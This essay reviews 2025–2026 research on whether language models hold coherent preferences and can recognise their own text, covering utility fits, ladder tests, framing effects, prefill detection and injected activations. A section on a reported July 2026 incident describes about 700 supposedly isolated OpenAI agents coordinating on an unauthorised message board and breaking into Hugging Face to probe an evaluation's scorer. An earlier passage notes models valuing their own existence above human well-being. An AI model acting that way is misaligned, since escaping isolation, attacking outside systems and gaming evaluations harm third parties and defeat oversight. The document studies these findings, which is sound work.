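Suppose every variance is 0.5, which makes the square root 1. If a model chooses the parrot over a coffee mug 82% of the time, the parrot's average is 0.9 above the mug's. If it chooses $5,000 over the parrot 73% of the time, the money's average is 0.6 above the parrot's. The money's average is then 1.5 above the mug's. From this the formula predicts, before anyone has tested that pair, that the model will choose the money over the mug 93% of the time.

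The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the default procedure covers only about 9,000 of them. Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on comparisons they had left out of the fitting. The utilities predicted GPT-4o's choices with 92.0% accuracy, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random.

The largest models' preferences also rarely went in circles. A model that prefers the parrot to the mug, the mug to the money and the money to the parrot has no consistent ranking. Choosing by coin toss would produce such a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Mazeika's team concluded that language models develop value systems as they get larger, including values that nobody intended. For example, some models' choices implied that they valued their own existence above human well-being.

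### What a good fit leaves open

A collection of separate learned links could pass these tests. Suppose training has linked each description to a degree of approval, much as the smoker's history has linked coffee to cigarettes. A model that picks the description with the higher degree of approval will never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because degrees of approval can be ranked from lowest to highest. One utility for each description would then predict its choices very well. But the 500 utilities would only summarize 500 links that have no common cause.

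The test on left-out comparisons doesn't rule this out. It pairs outcomes whose utilities the researchers have already fitted, so it doesn't show what the model would do if an outcome changed. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, point out that philosophers often think such representations tell us little, since one can fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices without learning how the agent will choose in new cases.

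Some of Mazeika's other results are harder to explain by separate links. If getting $100 has a utility of 0.8 and getting nothing has a utility of −0.4, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0.2. Larger models followed this averaging rule more closely, even when they had to estimate the odds themselves, as with an election result. A fixed degree of approval for each description would not produce that pattern unless the approval already took the odds into account.

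Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. Larger models named the option with the highest fitted utility more often. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did so only 36.6% of the time, so a ranking can predict a model's forced choices without determining its answers to open-ended questions.

The team also found that larger models have more similar utilities, and suspected overlapping training text was the reason. This supports the origin claim, but it doesn't show whether the utilities now work together. They may not even belong to the network as a whole, since the models answered as their usual assistant persona and might rank the outcomes differently as another character.

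### Making an option better one step at a time

If the woman who stopped smoking prefers a week at her brother's cabin to a new bicycle, better weather at the cabin shouldn't make her choose the bicycle. Ajayi and colleagues used this idea to test whether a model's preferences carry over to new cases. They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a seven-step "ladder". A ladder about a recession, for instance, might run from a severe slump to a barely noticeable one.

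People reviewed the ladders for faults, and another model, GPT-5.5, checked whether each step was better than the one below. One hundred ladders passed. The researchers then compared every step with the same 30 statements from related subjects, asking each question 20 times. For each ladder and comparison statement, this gives seven percentages, one for each step, showing how often the model being tested chose that step over the statement. The percentages should never fall as the steps improve. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate the rule with these two curves.

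| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| Fails | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 48% | 75% | 90% |

The second curve fails because the model chooses step 5 slightly less often than step 4, although step 5 is better. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model produces 3,000 curves, and its score is the percentage that pass. The researchers tested some models both with and without *reasoning*, which means working through the question in writing before answering.

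| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning affected coherence more than size did. Nano, the smallest version, scored higher with reasoning than Standard, the largest, did without it. In other models, reasoning made little difference or lowered the score. Coherence didn't rise steadily with size either, since GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than Standard both with and without reasoning. That counts against Mazeika's claim that coherence emerges with scale, though developers often train small models on the answers of larger ones, which makes such comparisons hard to interpret.

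Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Standard chose the better of two steps on the same ladder 99.0% of the time when it compared them directly. But when it compared the steps with other statements, only 41.3% of its curves preserved the same order. Its ranking of step 5 above step 4 therefore doesn't reliably affect its other choices. The woman who has never compared her resolution with her plans for August has a similar fault.

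### How strict is the ladder test?

A curve fails if it dips even once, and the smallest possible dip, one answer out of 20, counts the same as a complete reversal. If the percentages in the passing curve were a model's true chances of choosing each step, and its 20 answers varied independently, chance alone would produce at least one dip more than half the time. The real problem is probably smaller, because the researchers set the models to give their most likely answer each time, and the models mostly gave the same answer in nearly all 20 trials.

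The models do better on less strict measures. The best-fitting curve that never changes direction accounted for 93% of the variation on average, and 77% of curves had a statistically reliable trend. Knowing the step also helped to predict held-out choices. Most models therefore respond to improvements, but with local reversals that one stable ranking would not produce.

The test can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that always chose the comparison statement would score 100% while ignoring the ladder. Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, but it also had the smallest share of curves with a reliable trend (58%), and its average curve was notably flat. Flatness can be sensible, since no improvement in a parrot's plumage should outweigh the end of a war, but it means a high score isn't always evidence that a model is sensitive to what makes an outcome good.

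Scores also varied by subject. With reasoning off, the models averaged 68% on ladders about life and species but only 40% on religion and 38% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. This is plausible and fits the view that models learn preferences separately from different writers. But the evidence is weak, because only one of the 100 ladders was about religion and only three were about personal freedom.

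### When the wording changes the decision

The ladder test changes the outcome itself, but a test can also change only how the outcome is described, which shouldn't affect the choice. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) ran this kind of test on nine leading models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that it should intervene at once.

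The researchers worded this situation in five ways without changing the relevant facts. They combined each wording with five levels of harm, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school, and ran every combination 100 times. At a single level of harm, rewording alone changed how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points. No model was coherent in all three jobs, and success in one didn't predict success in another.

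A change of 99 points means that the model almost always intervened under one wording and almost never under another, so the wording determined its choice. The dilemmas were hard and both choices were defensible, and a person who can't decide in such a case may also be swayed by small things. But an undecided agent that chose at random would intervene about half the time under every wording. This was the largest change the team found, and most were presumably smaller. Even so, the model's behavior looks more like responses to separate cues than like one policy for leaks.

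### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

Rats that have learned to dislike a food press a lever less often to get it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for a similar effect in language models. They changed what good work would achieve and checked whether the work changed.

They first fitted utilities for seven models, as Mazeika's team had. The outcomes concerned saving people of various religions or nationalities, saving animals of various species, and adopting various policies. The utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting with 94.4% accuracy on average, so the models' rankings were at least as orderly as in the earlier work.

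The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The instructions described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, the model wrote one version for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged which version was better without seeing the promised outcome. There were 8,400 pairs, and the percentages leave out ties.

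If the models' rankings reflected goals that guided their work, the versions written for highly ranked outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the time, which is no different from chance. The researchers also changed other parts of the instructions to test whether the judges could tell better work from worse.

| First version | Second version | First version won | 95% confidence interval |
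|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urged to do well | Not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

So the models could write better when the instructions urged them to, and the judges could detect the improvement. Making the preferred outcome even more attractive didn't help. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome. The result was the same when the models could reason before writing. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't work as incentives, and that choices between descriptions are therefore poor evidence of desires.

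### Missing motivation or constant effort?

The models may prefer some outcomes and still work equally hard for all of them, just as a good doctor treats patients she dislikes as carefully as those she likes. Post-training would encourage this even effort, since it rewards helpful and accurate answers to all kinds of requests.

Urging the models to do well improved their work, so they weren't always doing their best. But they may have a usual level of effort that they raise only when asked, which is compatible with the null result. That result shows that the ranking doesn't govern how well the models write, but the ranking might govern something else.

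The result for harmful outcomes complicates both explanations. In this case, a promised consequence did change the quality of the work, so the models weren't ignoring the sponsor. But Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid helping with them. The poorer work may therefore come from a learned tendency to put less effort into anything that sounds harmful, which has little to do with how the model ranks countries or animals.

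The models may also have doubted that any sponsor existed. In Heyes and Dickinson's terms, Zhou and Ackerman varied the desire but not the belief. A model that thought the competition was fictional would have no reason to work harder for a cause, even if it really preferred that cause. Human volunteers who thought the sponsor was imaginary might also write much the same essay for every cause.

A better test would limit how much effort the model can spend. Suppose a model has written essays for two causes and can revise only one. A conscientious worker with real preferences should revise the essay for the cause it prefers, while a model without them should show no pattern. But choosing an essay is again close to a forced choice, so researchers would also have to measure how long the model kept working on it.

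*Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persist at a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the money. Zhou and Ackerman describe work by Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. These results suggest that a model's preferences affect only some kinds of behaviour. A single set of goals ought to have broader effects, unless those goals include a norm of doing good work for everyone.

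### What models say they like

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) found more agreement between what models said and what they did. They asked several Claude models hundreds of times what they would most like to talk about, to identify each model's favourite topics. They then put the model in a virtual house with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters about the favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model. After a tour, the model could go anywhere and read any letter it liked. The researchers later added costs and rewards.

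The models' stated preferences reliably correlated with where they went and what they read, though more strongly in some models and conditions than in others. This is better evidence than another forced choice, because the model had to act on its preference over many steps. But one association with a topic could explain both the stated preference and the behavior. If a question about its interests tends to make a model write about philosophy, the same association may draw it to a room full of letters about philosophy. When the models answered a questionnaire on well-being, harmless changes to the prompts generally changed their answers.

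Other studies found larger gaps. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' answers to general questions with their choices in particular situations. For example, they asked a model whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations, then had it choose "she" or "he" in a sentence about a nurse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference between answers and choices was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

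Some of those differences aren't inconsistencies, however. One general question was whether *people* care more about looks than money when they choose a partner. In the matching situation, the model had to play Peter and choose between Veronica and Flora. Someone could believe that most people put looks first and still, as Peter, choose Veronica for her higher salary.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating the same preferences in two ways, from standard one-off decisions and from games in which the result also depends on another player. The models' choices seemed to give more weight to the other player's payoff and to the environment in the one-off decisions than in the games. The estimated weight on the environment was substantially lower in games for every model. People may also be generous in a questionnaire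 and compete hard in a game, so this difference needn't set models apart from us. But it means that weights fitted in one setting can't be treated as the model's general goals.

### Repeated mistakes and scattered mistakes

All these experiments test whether a model's choices agree with one another. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) instead studied models' mistakes. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal should keep making the same kind of mistake, but if it has no particular goal, its mistakes should vary from one attempt to the next.

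To measure this, the researchers asked a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its total error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always gives the same answer, and approaches 1 as more of the error comes from variance.

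Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A. One model answers B every time, while another answers B, C and D equally often. Hägele and colleagues tried several ways of measuring error, including one that uses squared differences. By that measure, both models have a total error of 2. The first model's error is all bias. The second model's average answer is one third each of B, C and D, so its squared bias is 1² + 3 × (1/3)² = 1.33. The remaining 0.67 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.67/2, or 33%.

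| Answers, when A is right | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| B, C and D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B, C or D | 0.01 | 0.19 | 93% |

As the last two rows show, a model that is usually right gets a high score even if it always makes the same mistake, because most of its error comes from the difference between its right and wrong answers. This version of error-incoherence would therefore hardly distinguish rare but consistent pursuit of a wrong goal from occasional confusion.

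Hägele and colleagues tested models on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hard questions take longer and could have explained this pattern, so the team also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts varied more, although they were about as accurate. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share of their error that came from variance stayed the same or rose. The researchers expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

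That forecast goes well beyond the measurements. Calculating bias requires a known right answer, or at least a known target, and nobody has one for a model's own goals, if it has any. Varied behaviour can also serve one goal. The smoker might refuse a cigarette by shaking her head on Wednesday, leaving the room on Thursday and chewing gum on Friday. An experimenter who recorded only her movements would find high variance and miss the resolution behind them. The models in the study (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family) also all date from 2025.

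### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents failed in a way that looked quite different from scattered mistakes. During a cybersecurity evaluation, agents belonging to OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, investigated their behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack, which lasted about three days. METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

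Independent random errors would not lead 700 agents to the same target or keep them working on it together, so the incident is good evidence that recent agents can persistently pursue an unintended aim. It doesn't refute Hägele's averages, because it was one event, noticed because of its consequences, and most failures may still be scattered. But it makes it risky to assume that an agent's mistakes will become random and harmless as tasks get longer.

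The agents may have coordinated without each having a stable goal of its own. Like the men pulling the cart, they could respond to one another, and a message from one could set the next step for many others. They were also all in the same kind of evaluation. Even if every agent wanted to understand the scorer, that aim was limited to one task. An agent could pursue it for days and still rank recessions inconsistently, or write no better for a cause it prefers than for one it doesn't.

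Researchers could test why the agents acted together by recreating the situation in a closed simulation and announcing halfway through that the score no longer counted. If the agents were pursuing a better score, most of them should stop, including those that had received no message telling them to stop. If each agent was only continuing what earlier messages had prompted, the attack should continue until the messages changed.

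## Whether a language model can tell what it meant to say

Agents that act on one another's messages, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, need some way to tell their own plans from text that others wrote. The same problem can come up in an ordinary chat, where someone else can write the beginning of a model's answer and the model continues as if the words were its own. Researchers call the inserted text a *prefill* and have used it for a test much like the choice blindness experiments. They put a word into the model's answer and then ask whether the model meant to say it. If the model answers "no", it may have retained some trace of what it had been about to say, or it may answer that way just because the word looks odd.

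### Planting an intention

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish these two explanations in a range of Claude models. He asked each model to read a sentence, such as one about a ticking clock, and immediately say what word came to mind, but he had already filled in the answer with a random word, such as "bread". He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the models typically said they had not meant to say the word.

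Next he tried to give the model a false record of its intentions. He recorded its activations just before it answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average for 100 other words. This left a pattern for "bread", which he added to the model's activations while it processed the sentence, before the prefilled word. Claude Opus 4.1 then disowned "bread" less often. Injecting the pattern for an unrelated word didn't work as well, and injecting the right pattern after the prefill, while the model processed his question, had no such effect. Timing mattered similarly for the students in the "I Spy" experiment.

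When the model accepted the word, it invented a reason for having thought of it. In one case the reason was so strained that the model withdrew it, though Lindsey still counted the answer as a claim of intention.

The experiment shows that the model's answer depends on its earlier activations as well as the words in the conversation. It's less clear that those activations amount to an intention. The injected pattern could have changed what the sentence seemed to be about, making "bread" a sensible response. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy the sentence, but a model could copy it correctly and still interpret it differently. He allows for a range of mechanisms between rereading the sentence and consulting a stored intention.

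### Noticing an injected thought

In another experiment, Lindsey told the models that he might inject a thought about some word, and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the word about 20% of the time. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the word, since otherwise it could have learned about the thought from its own answer. Under this rule, one trial failed because the model denied noticing anything after he injected "amphitheaters", used the word where it made no sense, and then corrected itself.

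The injection worked best about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. In the prefill test, it worked best just over halfway through, and injecting at the two-thirds point didn't work. Noticing an odd thought and checking whether an answer was intended therefore seem to involve different mechanisms.

Other researchers have reproduced the finding that models can detect injected thoughts, using models whose internals are public. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that information about the injection appears in the middle layers of one such model and weakens before the output, so the model's answers may understate what it detects. But *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that models often detect an injection but name the wrong concept. One model, Qwen, named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers were "apple".

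*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether models that notice an injection represent their own state, or only react to an irregularity and then report it. Someone can stumble on a stair that is slightly too high without thinking about her own mind. This objection has less force against the prefill test, where the injected pattern made the model *less* likely to report that something had gone wrong, and the effect was strongest when the pattern matched the prefilled word.

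### Confidence in its own words

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for a kind of recognition that doesn't depend on asking the model anything. They measured how uncertain a model is about the next word by its *entropy*:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of each possible next word (or piece of a word). If one word has a probability of 99.7% and another 0.3%, the entropy is 0.02. If six words are equally likely, it is 1.79. For the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, the median entropy was 0.02 on its own chat answers and 1.74 on text from the web.

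Chat answers and web pages differ in many ways, so Asvin G. and Lindsey also had five post-trained models answer the same 20 questions, then had each model process all the answers. Every model was more certain when continuing its own answers than when continuing any other model's. One model writing unusually predictable text can't explain this, since every model had the advantage only on its own answers. Among models of different sizes, the advantage was essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable strengths of a network's connections) and largest at about 70 billion.

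Base models showed almost no such effect. For Llama this is weak evidence, because the base model read answers that the post-trained version had written. The evidence is better for OLMo 3, whose developers released versions from several stages of training. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested each version on its own text:

- The base model showed no advantage.
- After training on example dialogues, the advantage appeared, but only when the text was in the assistant's part of a conversation.
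- After training on preferences between pairs of answers, it also appeared elsewhere.
- Reinforcement learning then made it larger.

It is surprising that training on dialogues and preferences was enough, because those stages don't require a model to practise on text while producing it.

It is unclear whether the model recognizes its text in any interesting sense. Asvin G. and Lindsey found a pattern in Llama's activations that tracked how surprising the latest word was. Shifting the activations towards less surprise made the model more certain about what came next. A model's own text contains few surprising words, so each expected word could make the next prediction more confident. Even a base model became more certain as it generated text if it was restricted to fairly likely words. This process doesn't require the model to represent the text as its own. Similarly, the smoker can find her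 own handwriting easy to read without noticing that it is hers, and learned associations could explain that quite well.

### A topic chosen in advance

A plan for the answer would be harder to explain in this way. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and collected 50 answers to each. The post-trained model repeated the same topic much more often than the base model did. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the post-trained model selects a topic before producing its first word. The repetition alone is weak evidence of a plan, because a person who always says "pizza" may be answering from habit.

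They then began the answer with "Haggis is". After the prompt "Describe haggis", the model would have written this opening anyway. After "Think of a food", the opening conflicted with the topic the model would probably have chosen. For all eight subjects, the post-trained model was less certain about the rest of its answer after a conflicting opening. The base model was more certain, perhaps because the opening narrowed a choice that was otherwise open.

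Llama could also report a prefill when asked. Asvin G. and Lindsey told it that there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the start of its answer, and asked it to finish the answer, examine it and judge whether this had happened. They then replaced the results that the model had stored while processing the user's prompt, "Think of a food", with those for "Describe haggis", and left the text of the answer unchanged.

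In the five subjects where short prefills reliably led to detection, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. Afterward it was below 0.01 in four of them and 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements. The swap could also make the model report a prefill when it had chosen its own topic and had correctly denied a prefill. This was possible in all eight subjects, though the timing of the swap mattered in some. The verdicts for food were as follows:

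| Stored results for the prompt | Answer on the model's own topic | Answer with a prefill about haggis |
|---|---|---|
| "Think of a food" | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| "Describe haggis" | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

A pure sum of learned links can't produce this table. Suppose the prompt and the answer each pushed the verdict towards "prefilled" by a fixed amount. "Describe haggis" would then have to push harder than "Think of a food" when the answer is on the model's own topic, but less hard when the answer is about haggis, which a fixed amount can't do. So the verdict depends on how the prompt and the answer fit together. An associationist could add a special link for haggis paired with haggis, but would then need others for hockey, mercury and sculpture.

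This is good evidence of a comparison, but I wouldn't be so quick to call one side of it an intention.

The stored results for "Describe haggis" also contain the request itself. The model may have judged that haggis was a normal answer to the question it had apparently received, without using any plan. To test this, researchers could use two open prompts that ask for the same thing in different words but lead the model to different foods. If swapping their stored results still changed the verdict, the verdict would depend on the chosen food and not only on the question.

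### One faculty or several?

If one faculty of authorship produced both the model's confidence in its own words and its verdicts about prefills, both should depend on the same information. Asvin G. and Lindsey split the effect of their swap into two parts, one along the patterns for surprise and uncertainty and the other containing everything else. The first part alone left the verdict unchanged, but the second alone reversed it completely. The swap also worked when made after the model had finished its answer, just before the verdict, so the model seems to make the comparison behind its verdict when it has to report on a prefill, whereas its confidence changes as it writes.

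People can also judge that they did something without having felt themselves do it, so separate mechanisms needn't make a language model unusual. They also don't show that its intentions lack unity. An opening that departed from Llama's plan both made the model more uncertain and led it to report a prefill, so two mechanisms might be responding to the same plan.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a similar split in newer models. They used harmless choices where a model had a stable preference, such as between independent and blockbuster games, and inserted text (a "prefill") that favoured the other option. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 reported between 9% and 35% of the prefills, depending on where the text was, and never disowned an unaltered answer. Under the strongest prompting they tried, it detected 95% of the prefills in its reasoning.

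In 32% to 40% of cases, Opus 4.5 either returned to its usual preference while claiming the inserted text as its own, or reported the insertion but went along with it anyway. An unfamiliar style mainly made models more likely to report a prefill, while a conflict with their preference mainly made them more likely to return to that preference. So a model can return to its preference after an interruption it fails to report, much as the smoker's resolution can control a refusal she doesn't notice.

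Another experiment found a single mark in models' activations that has more than one use. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, gave 25 models the same text labelled as coming from the assistant, the user or the system. In 13 models, the mark set the assistant's version apart from the other two. Seven of these also recognised messages with the assistant label as their own when asked, and none of the 12 models without the mark did. If the mark and the recognition were unrelated, the chance of this pattern would be 0.004.

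Removing the mark from a message made the models stop claiming to have written it. Another test was a guessing game in which a message said its writer had chosen a secret number. The model had to let the user guess the number if the model had written the message, and had to guess it if the user had. Editing the mark could change which role the model took, although nobody had asked who wrote the message. The mark is therefore a small common cause of at least two kinds of behaviour, claiming a message and choosing a role in the game.

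However, the mark depends on the label, not on who produced the words. A prefill also has the assistant's label, so the mark would identify it as the model's own. The mark can also depend on trivial formatting. In one model, removing an empty block that precedes the assistant's messages lowered the model's probability of answering "you" from 0.79 to 0.10.

### How far the human comparison goes

According to *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026), the brain dampens sensations caused by the body's own actions using the same predictions that the comparator model uses to explain the sense of agency. A language model has lower uncertainty about its own text, which resembles this dampening. It also checks an answer against a stored topic, which resembles comparing predicted feedback with actual feedback.

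*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) offers a closer parallel. It describes small communicating agents that received an echo of each message they sent. The agents reacted as strongly when researchers falsified only the echo as when they were forced to send the wrong message. Without the echo, the reaction to a forced message disappeared in eight of ten trained agents. Detecting the mistake therefore seems to require both an internal record of the intended message and feedback about the actual one.

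In people, the comparison happens during the movement and helps correct it. Llama's verdict depends on a comparison made after the answer, so it is more like a judgment about authorship than a feeling of control. Li and colleagues liken their mark to the copy of a motor command, but that copy comes from the process that produces the movement, while the mark comes from reading a label.

The feedback also differs, since an arm can miss its target, while a model in an undisturbed conversation receives exactly the words it produced. Those words can still be unexpected, because the software usually draws each one at random according to the model's probabilities. If a model gives "bread" a 1% chance and the draw selects it, the model has produced the word, but a comparison with its plan could classify it as an accident, like a slip of the tongue. The prefill test therefore measures whether a word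 fits what the model was about to say, which isn't quite the same as whether the model produced it.

### Recognising earlier work

These experiments mostly used short prompts, whereas agents read long records in which their own words alternate with files, search results and messages from others. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test whether the effects they found also occur in such records. Llama 3.1 and the Claude models in Lindsey's study are also well behind the best current systems.

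Wang and colleagues did examine longer records, with inconsistent results. Opus 4.5 distinguished its own programming work from other models' fairly well but was near chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 did better on the chats. Some models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to identify work as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.6 classified nearly all the programming work as not its own, including most of its own successes. Hidden formatting tags also influenced the answers. When the researchers asked models only to continue a conversation containing a replaced reply, the models almost never mentioned the replacement.

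An agent may also come across its earlier work as a file, without the results it stored while writing it. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested whether GPT-5 and four other commercial models could recognise their own code in this situation. Raw accuracy ranged from 38% to 67%, but this mostly reflected how readily each model claimed authorship. After correcting for that, accuracy was between 49% and 58%, close to guessing, and surface style explained the models' limited success. People might do no better at recognising something routine they typed a year ago, such as a shopping list.

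Researchers could test whether a plan persists through a long task by replacing one step in an agent's record with a different step written in the agent's style. Wang and colleagues found that imitating a model's style made it less likely to report a prefill, so the agent might well claim the new step as its own. If it still went back and did what it had originally planned, the plan would still be guiding its work.
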